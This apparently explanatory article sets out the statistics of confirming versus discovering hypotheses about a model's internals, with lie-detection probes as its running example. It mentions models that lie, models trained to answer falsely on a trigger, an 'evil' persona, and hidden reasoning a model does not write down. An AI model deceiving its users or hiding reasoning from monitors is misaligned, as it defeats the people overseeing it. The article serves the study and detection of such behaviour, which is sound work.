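# Why it is statistically easier to confirm a specific hypothesis about a model's internals than to discover an unknown one

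## What is tested and what is searched for inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Researchers can read every number a network computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. In a targeted test, a researcher starts with a specific claim, such as "this pattern appears when the model lies", and chooses the measurement and threshold before looking at the data. In an open-ended search, the researcher has to find the claim as well as support it. A targeted test usually needs less data and gives fewer false alarms, but it cannot detect failures that nobody thought to test for.

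AI developers both test for specific things inside a model and search for unknown ones. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has turned from the long-term aim of understanding networks completely towards present-day safety work. Part of that work is monitoring models for misconduct they do not put into words, which requires knowing what to look for. Another part is tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, which falls somewhere between a test and a search because the behaviour is known but its mechanism is not.

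### Activations, directions, probes, features and circuits

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That comes to about 655,000 numbers for one token and nearly twenty million for a reply of thirty tokens. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, much as two numbers give a point on a map.

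A direction is a line in this space along which the network may encode a concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a direction for desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about a desperate character, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions they studied. The direction was active on a message from someone with no job, no savings and an eviction notice, although the message never mentions desperation.

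A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one named property. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a probe for truth, trained on the activation at the last token of simple true and false statements, many about cities. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the learned weights define a direction in activation space. To train the probe, someone must first label each statement as true or false. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a probe can find only a concept someone has decided to look for, and that its success shows the information is present but not that the network uses it.

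A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and each entry, called a feature, has its own direction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual training objective. If *x* is the activation, *x̂* the reconstruction and *z* the list of feature strengths, training minimises

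‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the term with λ penalises the use of many features at once. One feature in an early autoencoder turned out to be active on Arabic text. Nobody had specified this feature in advance. A person or another language model names a feature afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and a dictionary for a single layer can hold about 262,000 features.

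Directions and features concern what the activations contain, while a circuit concerns how the network computes something. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with most of their connections set to zero, on Python code. They isolated the circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, which has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer marks where a quotation mark is and whether it is single or double, and a later layer looks up the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. To check their circuits, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside them at its average value, and the models still did the tasks. When they removed the circuits, performance collapsed.

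### The parts of a statistical test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain direction is active when a model lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) study nearly this case in *The Geometry of Lies*. They define a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and they take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Their hardest questions are on hazardous subjects, where the model sometimes denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. In 190 replies, Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the size described above, wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The wording can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies, which is a good reason to look at the activations.

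One way to get a candidate direction *d* is from role-play: Al Zami and colleagues take the average activation over replies in deceptive roles and subtract the average over replies in honest roles. If *z* is the activation averaged over the tokens of a new reply, its score is

*s*(*z*) = *z* · *d* / ‖*d*‖

That is one number per reply, higher for a suspected lie.

The null hypothesis is that the effect looked for is absent. In the simplest version, lies score no higher on average than honest replies. A false alarm (type I error) is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a miss (type II error) is failing to reject a false one. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect, or one minus the probability of a miss. Researchers commonly accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1% and a miss rate between 5% and 20%, according to *How to calculate sample size in animal and human studies*.

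Power depends on that chosen false-alarm rate, on the sample size and on the effect size. In the example the effect size δ is the gap between the average score of lies and that of honest replies, divided by the spread of scores among replies of one kind. It measures the signal in units of noise. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, and the researcher has *n* lies and *n* honest replies, then

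power = Φ(δ√(*n*/2) − *c*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *c* is the threshold, 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 2.326 for 1%. For an effect of half a noise unit (δ = 0.5) the formula gives:

| Replies of each kind | Power at 5% false alarms | Power at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 23% |
| 50 | 80% | 57% |
| 100 | 97% | 89% |

Reading across a row shows that, with the data fixed, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Only more data or a larger effect reduces both. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so if the effect is half as large, the researcher needs about 200 replies of each kind to get the power that 50 gave before. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, observes that the effect size is also the quantity a researcher knows least about in advance.

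The 50 replies in the table are enough only if the researcher already knows that lies score higher rather than lower. A researcher who had to allow for either direction would need 63.

A direction can carry information about lying but be too weak to flag individual lies reliably. With an effect of 0.5 noise units (δ = 0.5), fifty honest replies and fifty lies will usually be enough to confirm that the direction carries some information about lying. But if the researcher sets a threshold that flags only 1% of honest replies, it will catch about 3% of lies. Catching half of the lies with the same 1% false-positive rate requires an effect of 2.3 noise units.

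The null hypothesis also needs to be chosen carefully, because the lies and the honest denials in the example answer different questions, so many directions could separate them for reasons unrelated to lying. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compare their direction with 1,000 random directions scored on the same replies, rather than with pure chance, and credit a direction only if it does better than nearly all of those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead recommends a comparison with a network whose weights are random. In its test case, a simple probe on the activations of an untrained BERT, an older language model, predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Since a probe can beat chance on a network that has learned nothing, the more informative null hypothesis is that an untrained network would have done as well.

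### Four things the searcher may not know

In the running example, the targeted tester has a direction, a layer at which to read it, examples labelled as lies or honest replies, and a threshold. The searcher may not know where to look, which direction to read, which inputs trigger the behaviour, or even what question to ask.

The choice of layer matters because most of a network may show no signal. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained deception probes at successive layers of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers, and fell slightly towards the end. A searcher who read only an early layer would conclude that there was no signal to find.

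Even at the right layer, the direction could lie anywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions. The best detector for a signal of known shape in Gaussian noise is the matched filter, but a searcher can't use it because the shape here is the unknown direction. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, removed it from the activations and looked again. They counted about 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. With so many directions, a searcher is more likely to find one. But "the lie direction" may be a misleading phrase, and a tester who confirms one direction may have confirmed only a small part of how the model encodes deception.

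Some behaviours appear only on particular inputs. Al Zami and colleagues include a model that other researchers trained to answer falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with a trained-in "evil" persona also responds to a trigger, and activity along the persona's direction rises sharply when the trigger is present and stays low otherwise. If the searcher's data contain no trigger, the effect size in those data is zero, and collecting more of the same data won't help. If one input in a hundred contains the trigger, the average shift shrinks a hundredfold, and a comparison of averages that needed 50 replies of each kind now needs about 500,000. Other statistics detect rare large deviations better than an average does, but they also need some triggered inputs.

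The question is the most basic of the four. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, specified beforehand ("does this text mention dogs?"), from tasks where it is an output ("which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline?"). The output can be a familiar concept, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish finding the roles of given components from finding the components for given roles. Without a question, the searcher also lacks labels, because a label is an answer to a question. Someone told to look for "anything of concern" cannot sort replies into lies and honest answers until they realize that lying is the concern.

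Many investigations lack only some of the four. Training a probe, for example, is a search over directions and often over layers, but the researcher already has the question and the labels. The probe becomes a targeted test when the researcher freezes its weights and threshold and applies it to new examples. The examples must be new because, according to *Preregistration of exploratory research*, the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it.

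Some recent work on neural networks follows this rule strictly. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a paper on networks trained on fluid flow, fixed its hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code in advance. For two of its studies, software blocked access to the test data until the registered plan was in place. *Before the Choice* (2026), on language models, froze its predictors and thresholds, evaluated them once on 293 pairs of examples, and recorded a negative verdict after three of the planned comparisons failed. Later analysis found a difference between the options a model chose and those it did not, which the paper presented as a hypothesis for a new study with fresh test data rather than as a finding.

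### Three meanings of "easier"

When people say that it is easier to confirm a hypothesis than to discover one, they may mean that confirmation needs less data for the same statistical power, that it produces fewer false findings, or that the researcher doesn't have to come up with the hypothesis.

Needing less data and producing fewer false findings are both statistical advantages, and one can be partly traded for the other. A search that tries many hypotheses can use a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, but this lowers its power. Thinking of the hypothesis also takes work, but avoiding that work is not a statistical advantage. To obtain their role-play directions, Al Zami and colleagues took 26 published roles, wrote ten more, had another model grade 5,250 role-played replies, and kept 3,599 of them. The power formula does not include this work. If we compare the effort of testing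 a ready-made hypothesis with the effort of both finding and testing one, we credit statistics with a saving that came from someone else's earlier work.

For the same effect size, data and overall rate of false alarms, a correctly specified test has at least as much power as a search that includes it. A test is correctly specified if its hypothesis has the right layer, direction and sign, and if it is the best test for that effect. A search includes the test if it tries the same hypothesis among others. When the effect is large, the test and the search can perform equally well. With an effect of five noise units and a hundred replies of each kind, both would find it practically every time.

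## What each additional test costs

A search has to meet a stricter threshold than a single test, but the amount of data it needs grows far more slowly than the number of hypotheses. Testing 34 million hypotheses takes between seven and eight times as much data as testing one, provided the true hypothesis is on the list and the researcher knows how long the list is.

### From one test to millions

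Take a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, whose threshold *c* is 1.645 standard errors above zero. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the result. A real effect of size δ raises the expected result to δ√*n* standard errors, where *n* is the amount of data. Chance will sometimes pull the actual result below its expected value, so for 80% power the expected value has to clear the threshold by a margin *b* of 0.842 standard errors. Setting δ√*n* equal to *c* + *b* and solving for *n* gives

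*n* = (*c* + *b*)² / δ²

One test therefore needs (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.2 units of data, where a unit is 1/δ². When the researcher compares two groups, such as lies and honest replies, both averages are noisy, so a unit is 2/δ² replies of each kind. For an effect of half a noise unit (δ = 0.5), a unit of data is eight replies of each kind, so the test needs 6.2 × 8 ≈ 50 of each, as in the earlier table.

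Suppose the researcher has no particular feature in mind and tests all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder. Even if none of them is related to lying, a 5% threshold will flag about 1,600. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold, α, by the number of tests, *m*. The probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities for each test, which is now *m* × α/*m* = α. This is true however the features are correlated, although the correction is stricter than necessary when the correlations are strong.

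The formula for *n* stays the same, and only *c* changes:

| Hypotheses tested | Threshold *c* | Units of data | Compared with one test | Replies of each kind (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 11.7 | 1.9 times | 94 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 22 | 3.6 times | 179 |
| 32,768 | 4.67 | 30 | 4.9 times | 243 |
| 262,144 | 5.08 | 35 | 5.7 times | 280 |
| 34 million | 5.93 | 46 | 7.4 times | 367 |

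The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of *m*, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly as exp(−*c*²/2). Making the tail ten times smaller requires raising *c*² by only about 4.6, and in the table each tenfold increase in the list adds a little over five units of data. The first few additional tests cause the largest proportional increases. In *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) found that in genetics ten tests need 70% more data than one, while ten million need only 13% more than one million. Their tests are two-sided, so the first test needs more data than in the table and the increase from one test to ten is smaller. Even a trillion tests would need only about nine times as much data as one.

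Searching many features is a much bigger problem for a researcher who cannot collect more data. With the running example's 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and an effect of half a noise unit, a single test has 96% power, while a search over 32,768 features has 10% after correction for multiple testing.

Some researchers preserve more statistical power by accepting a less strict guarantee, such as a limit on the false discovery rate, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies to sparse autoencoder features. With only a few tests, the strict guarantee sacrifices little power. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning that a model does not write down, treats its sixteen main comparisons (two models, four datasets and two software set-ups) as one family. Seven of the sixteen were significant at the 5% level.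 Six remained significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less demanding version of Bonferroni with the same guarantee. The seventh was a negative control, included because the effect should be absent there.

### Searches that nobody has counted

Particle physicists call the same problem the look-elsewhere effect. When they don't know the mass of a new particle, they scan a range of masses for a bump, an excess of events over the known background. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, distinguish two probabilities. The local probability is the chance that background alone would produce such a bump at the mass where it appeared. The global probability is the chance that it would do so anywhere in the range. The trial factor is the global probability divided by the local one. For a list of independent hypotheses and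 a small local probability, it is roughly *m*, the number of hypotheses, as in the Bonferroni correction. In a scan, it depends on the number of effectively independent regions in the range and grows with the local significance.

In December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider reported an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV, where no known particle exists. In data from the ATLAS detector, the excess had a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations, meaning that background alone would produce one at least as significant at that mass and width about 1 time in 21,000. But the physicists had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths. *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) explains that they simulated many background-only experiments, searched each over the same range, and recorded its most significant excess. Compared with those, the real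 excess had a global significance of 2.1 standard deviations, or a probability of about 1 in 56. The trial factor, which is the ratio of the global probability to the local one, was therefore about 370.

The physicists could run a targeted test on the next year's data because the mass was now fixed. That data included almost four times as many collisions as in 2015, and *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reported no significant excess at that mass. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) attributes the 2015 bump to a statistical fluctuation that was "not that unlikely" given its global significance.

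A strong enough signal easily survives the correction for multiple tests. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that the ATLAS result for the Higgs boson fell from 5.9 standard deviations locally to 5.1 globally. They argue that the error comes from picking the largest of many results and comparing it with what a single test would produce by chance, and they object to calling the effect a penalty on searching. The same mistake is easy to make with a sparse autoencoder. The best of 32,768 features should be compared with the best of 32,768 on data where no effect exists. Comparing it with one typical feature will make it look far too good.

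Physicists can disagree about how large a search was. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) describe a student who counts the places searched in one analysis, a convener who counts every analysis in a research programme, and a spokesperson who counts everything the experiment has done. Each would get a different trial factor for the same bump. Grosso et al. therefore ask physicists to state which search space a global probability covers. They also warn about "look-elsewhen", in which an analyst who checks the data repeatedly as they come in has more chances to see an excess than one who looks once at the end.

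Interpretability researchers have the same kind of freedom. They can change the layer, the tokens they average over, the prompts, the measure of success and the rule for discarding odd examples. If someone tests twenty independent variants at the 5% level and reports the best, the chance of a false alarm is 64%. Correcting for twenty tests would be simple, but a reader who sees only the best variant can't do it.

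Researchers don't have to count the tests in an automated search, because a computer can repeat the whole search on data without an effect. The physicists did this with simulated background. A researcher comparing lies with honest replies can shuffle the labels and rerun the entire search, including the choice of layer and prompts, a few thousand times. The blog post *Interpretability As A Science* recommends this kind of shuffling to see what a measurement looks like when the hypothesis is false. According to Grosso and colleagues, the method remains valid for searches that use machine learning, but it takes a lot of computation when every repetition requires training the model again. The same applies to training a probe, which searches a continuous range of directions.

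Someone who spends a week reading passages that activate different features, and eventually finds a feature that seems to represent deception, has no value for *m* and no procedure to repeat on shuffled data. Their remaining option is to fix the hypothesis and test it on new examples, where it counts as one test and requires 6.2 units. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies the mechanisms of small language models, similarly argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly replace a claim that misses its mark with a weaker one.

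### When the guess was poor

A targeted test needs fewer resources, but a false hypothesis can easily pass by luck at the 5% level. If the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with, passing does not make it likely.

Suppose that a proportion π of the hypotheses researchers test are true. True hypotheses that pass make up power × π of all the tests, and false hypotheses that pass make up α × (1 − π). The probability that a positive result is true is therefore

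power × π / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this calculation famous in 2005, writing it in terms of the odds that a hypothesis is true rather than the probability. With a 5% false-alarm rate it gives:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result, 80% power | After a positive result, 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 80% |
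| 1 in 10 | 64% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 4% |
| 1 in 32,768 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, then at 80% power 8 of the true ones pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones. The 14% is those 8 divided by the roughly 58 that pass. At that power, a positive result is more likely true than false only if the hypothesis had a prior probability above about 6%.

Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as findings because of selective reporting or flexible analysis. If that proportion is 10%, the 94% in the table falls to 85% and the 14% falls to about 5%. Searching without counting the tests is one source of this bias.

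A low prior probability and a long list of hypotheses are the same problem. Suppose that exactly one of 32,768 features tracks lying, but the researcher doesn't know which. If the researcher tests one at random at the 5% level and gets a positive result, there is a 0.05% chance that it is the right feature. If the researcher instead tests all of them with the Bonferroni correction, the search will produce on average 0.8 true findings and 0.05 false ones, so about 94% of its findings will be true, the same as for a single test of a hypothesis with even odds. The correction makes up for the low prior, but it requires 30 units of data instead of 6.2.

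The number of units a targeted test saves therefore depends on why the researcher chose that target. If evidence raised a feature's probability from 1 in 32,768 to 1 in 2, the ordinary 5% threshold is enough. If evidence raised it only to 1 in 100, a positive result needs a threshold of about 0.05% to be equally trustworthy, and the test takes 17 units. Without any evidence, there is no real saving, because the looser threshold only lets in more false findings.

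### Candidate genes and genome-wide searches

Geneticists who study depression tried both approaches. From the 1990s, when reading many genetic variants was expensive, they tested candidate genes chosen for their supposed role in the illness. The favourite was the serotonin transporter gene, because many researchers believed that serotonin was central to depression. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and a search for articles on the subject returned more than 1,500 results. The review lists combined analyses of several studies for 26 genes. Seven of these genes had a significant association, when chance alone should have produced about one.

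Between 2000 and 2009, researchers published 103 studies of whether particular genes change the effect of stress and other circumstances on mental health and behaviour. The median sample was only 345 people, and 65% of the studies reported a positive result. Of the studies that tested an effect for the first time, 96% were positive, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate one.

These samples were too small to reliably detect the effects that later searches found. In a genome-wide study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence changed the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A single test needs about 34,100 people to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. With 345 people, the power is about 6%, so a positive result is almost as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true.

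In 2019, researchers tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, after registering their analysis plan. They had more than 99.99% power to detect effects of the size that earlier studies commonly reported. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had focused on a single variant. Only one of those 16 variants passed a threshold corrected for 16 tests, and only on one of eight measures of depression. Its effect was so small that detecting it would take more than 100,000 people. None of the variants changed the effect of trauma or poverty. As a group, the candidate genes were no more closely associated with depression than the rest of the genome.

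Geneticists stopped guessing which variants mattered and began testing across the whole genome. The usual significance threshold in these genome-wide studies is 5 in 100 million, which is 5% divided by about one million independent tests, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research. One such study combined data on 807,553 people and found 102 variants associated with depression.

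The 2019 researchers also compared the two approaches in the same data. They took the 16 strongest variants from an earlier genome-wide search and tested them on a new sample, at the same threshold they had used for the 16 candidate variants. When the outcome was a diagnosis of depression, three of the genome-wide variants passed and none of the candidates did. The researchers had expected two to seven of the genome-wide variants to pass, given their limited power to detect such small effects.

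This outcome doesn't contradict Ioannidis, who expected searches through many thousands of genes to be especially unreliable, because genome-wide studies use a much stricter threshold than his example does. In that example, a study with 60% power tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and ten of them are truly linked. At a threshold of 5%, a positive result has about a 0.1% chance of being true. At the genome-wide threshold of 5 in 100 million, with the same power, the chance is 99.9%.

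Maintaining power at such a threshold requires a larger sample, but the number of tests is not the main reason these studies are so large. Even a single test would need 34,100 people, about a hundred times the 345 in a typical candidate study. By Lazzeroni and Ray's figures, a million tests need about five times as much data as one, which raises the requirement to about 170,000 people.

### Favoured hypotheses about models

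Candidate-gene studies failed because the guesses were poor and the samples were too small to show that they were wrong, not because researchers tested specific hypotheses. A claim that some direction encodes deception is similarly weak if its main support is that it sounds plausible or that it fits a few striking examples. The claim is stronger if the researcher built the direction from labelled examples, because those examples are already evidence for it.

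The prior also depends on exactly what the researcher claims. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* points out that when thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little, any single favoured variant is unlikely to have a large, reliable effect. Similarly, Boxo and colleagues found many deception directions, so a well-chosen direction probably carries some information about deception, but the model's deception is much less likely to depend on that one direction.

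Researchers who study models can usually get new data more easily than geneticists can. Each time a hypothesis passes a fresh test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the odds that it is true go up sixteenfold. A hypothesis that starts at 1% rises to 14% after one pass, 72% after two and 98% after three. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, three such tests need a total of about 150 lies and 150 honest replies. However, repetition only protects against chance. A direction that separates the lies from the honest replies by their subject will pass all three tests.

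It also helps to compare the favoured feature with its rivals, as the 2019 researchers did when they compared candidate genes with the rest of the genome. *Interpretability As A Science* points out that showing one part of a network performs a function does not show that no other part performs it better. A researcher can test the favoured feature and search all 32,768 features without much extra data by splitting the permitted false-alarm rate, for example 2.5% for the test and 2.5% for the whole search. The test then needs 7.8 units of data instead of 6.2, and the search needs 32 instead of 30.

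## Why a known direction is easier to detect than an unknown one

A search over 32,768 features needs about five times as much data as a single test, provided the true direction is on the list. Without a list, the direction could point anywhere in the activation space. In the small model Llama 3 8B, that space has 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher who does not know the direction needs about 37 times as much data as one who does. The 37-fold figure comes from signal detection theory, which engineers use in radar and radio. Researchers can use the same theory to calculate how much a roughly correct guess helps and how many labelled examples they need to learn a good one.

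### The best test for a known direction

Suppose that lying shifts a model's activation by a fixed amount *s*, a list of 4,096 numbers. On an honest reply, the activation *x* is only noise, meaning variation between replies due to other things, such as subject and wording. On a lie, *x* = *s* + noise. Suppose also that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve in every direction) with mean zero, and that the researcher knows its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each of the 4,096 numbers varies and how each pair varies together.

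The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test. The researcher works out how probable the observed activation would be if the signal were present and how probable it would be if it were absent, and reports a signal when the ratio exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* − ½ *s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*

Only the first term depends on the activation, so the best score is *s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*, the matched filter. Its average is zero for honest replies and *s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s* for lies, and its variance is *s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s* for both. Dividing the gap between the averages by the spread gives the separation

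*d*′ = √(*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*)

This is the effect size δ of the best possible score. Its square is the signal energy, which must be 6.2 for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Averaging *n* activations divides the noise variance by *n* and so multiplies the energy by *n*, which is why a single test needs 6.2 units of data.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ matters because noise in one part of the activation can help cancel noise in another. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with a noise variance of 1, and lying adds 1 to the first number and nothing to the second. The second number is useless if the two noises are independent, but if their correlation is 0.9, the best score is the first number minus 0.9 times the second. The subtraction removes most of the shared noise and raises *d*′ from 1 to 2.3, so the test needs less than a fifth as much data. A number can therefore have a large weight in the filter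 even if lying doesn't change it.

The researcher needs to know where to look for the signal, but not how strong it is. Vio and Andreani (2016), in *On the Correct Estimate of the Probability of False Detection*, explain that the same filter is best at every strength, although its power can't be calculated in advance if the strength is unknown. If an astronomer filters a whole image and treats the highest peak as if they had chosen its position beforehand, the look-elsewhere effect returns. Vio and Andreani calculate that, at a threshold of four standard deviations, this makes a false detection seem about 30 times less likely than it is.

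### Learning the filter from labels

In practice the researcher has to estimate *s*. With labelled replies, the natural estimate is the average activation over lies minus the average over honest replies. If μ₊ and μ₋ are these two averages, putting the estimate into the matched filter gives the direction

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the direction that maximises the variance between the two classes relative to the variance within them, which gives the same formula.

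*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how language models represent true and false statements, also uses this formula for a probe. It explains the probe as whitening followed by projection. Whitening rescales and mixes the numbers in the activation until the noise has the same variance in every direction. The probe then projects the result onto the whitened difference between the averages. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that this probe is equivalent to LDA. After whitening, the noise forms a round cloud with a radius of one unit, and *d*′ is the length of the signal.

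Many researchers leave out Σ⁻¹ and use the plain difference of means, as Al Zami and colleagues did for their role-play direction. This gives the same direction as the matched filter when the noise has equal variance in all directions, though a slightly weaker condition is enough. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions agree if and only if the difference of means is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which means that noise along the difference is uncorrelated with noise at right angles to it.

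Otherwise the difference of means needs more data than the matched filter, and how much more depends on how uneven the noise is. If the variance in the noisiest direction is κ times the variance in the quietest, it needs at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times as much. That limit is 2.8 times for κ = 9 and about 25 times for κ = 100. The example with two correlated numbers has κ = 19 and reaches its limit of 5.3 times.

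Researchers may still prefer the simpler direction because Σ is hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. However, the covariance can be estimated without labels. If lies and honest replies have the same noise, the covariance of an unlabelled mixture differs from Σ only by a term along the difference of means, and this term does not change the direction of *w*. A researcher with a few hundred labelled lies can therefore estimate the covariance from a much larger unlabelled collection, as long as it contains the same sort of replies.

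### When the direction could be anything

A searcher who does not know *s* can't compute the matched filter, but can still use the energy detector, which whitens the activation and measures its squared length, *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*. If the result is larger than expected from noise alone, something has probably been added.

*Matched Topological Subspace Detector* (2025) gives the averages and variances that determine its performance. In *D* dimensions, noise alone has an average energy of *D* with a variance of 2*D*. A signal of energy *E* raises the average to *D* + *E* and the variance to 2*D* + 4*E*. With thousands of dimensions both distributions are close to bell curves, so the requirement for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate is

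*E* = 1.645 √(2*D*) + 0.842 √(2*D* + 4*E*)

In 4,096 dimensions, the energy of the noise averages 4,096 and typically fluctuates by about 91. The solution is *E* ≈ 229, compared with 6.2 for the matched filter, so the searcher needs 37 times as much data. If lies and honest replies differ by half a noise unit, the searcher needs about 1,800 replies of each kind instead of 50.

The energy detector needs more data because the signal lies along one direction while the noise comes from all 4,096 dimensions. Fluctuations in the total noise grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, and so does the ratio between the amounts of data the two detectors need. That ratio is about 19 in 1,024 dimensions and 74 in 16,384. *Interstellar Communication* (2011), which compares the same two detectors for radio signals from other civilisations, treats the result as a case of the general principle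 that a detector becomes more sensitive as it uses more specific knowledge about the signal.

The 37-fold figure assumes that the unknown direction is the same in every lie, so the researcher can average the lies' activations before measuring the length. If each lie shifts the activation in a different direction, the shifts cancel in the average, and the researcher has to measure the squared length for each reply and add up the results. Suppose the average honest activation is known and each lie shifts the activation by half a noise unit. Detecting the lies then takes 25 of them if the researcher knows the direction of each shift, about 900 if the direction is unknown but constant, and about 800,000 if it is unknown and different each time.

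Even so, the energy detector is the right test for someone with no better information. Anderson, Brady and colleagues (2000), in *An excess power statistic for detection of burst sources of gravitational radiation*, wanted to detect merging black holes before physicists could calculate the shape of the resulting waves. They proved that measuring energy is optimal when only a burst's duration and frequency band are known. Those two facts determine the number of dimensions the burst can occupy. With up to about 200 dimensions, the method can detect a source at least half as far away as a set of matched filters can. It is not competitive for merging neutron stars, whose long signals occupy more than 20,000 dimensions.

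Narrowing down the dimensions therefore helps even if the direction within them remains unknown. Someone who knows that the signal lies within a particular set of 100 dimensions needs six or seven times as much data as someone who knows the direction, rather than 37 times as much.

### Lists and rough guesses

Researchers usually know something about the direction without knowing it exactly. They may have a guess based on another model or another kind of lie, or a dictionary of features that might include the right one.

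If the guess is wrong by some angle, the separation falls from *d*′ to ρ*d*′, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the whitened guess and the whitened truth. The researcher then needs 1/ρ² times as much data. A cosine of 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees, adds only 23%. A cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees, multiplies the requirement by four. The table compares several states of knowledge in 4,096 dimensions, again for 80% power and 5% false alarms:

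| What the researcher has | Units of data |
|---|---|
| The exact direction | 6.2 |
| A guess with a cosine of 0.7 | 13 |
| 32,768 directions, one of them exact | 30 |
| 32,768 directions, the best with a cosine of 0.7 | 62 |
| A guess with a cosine of 0.3 | 69 |
| No direction (energy detector) | 229 |
| A random guess, with a typical cosine of 1/64 | 25,000 |

A single guess is more efficient than the energy detector if its cosine with the true direction is above about 0.16, meaning the two are within about 81 degrees of each other. In 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is ten times larger than a random direction would typically have, although it would be a very poor guess in a space of few dimensions. A dictionary of 32,768 directions is more efficient than the energy detector if its best entry has a cosine above about 0.36 with the true direction.

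A dictionary of irrelevant directions is worse than no dictionary. The closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.07 with the true direction, so searching them would take about 6,000 units of data. A longer list does not solve this, because it would need more than 10²⁵⁰ entries to guarantee that every possible direction lies within 60 degrees of one of them. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary helps a search only if training has placed its entries near directions the model uses.

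### What it costs to learn a direction

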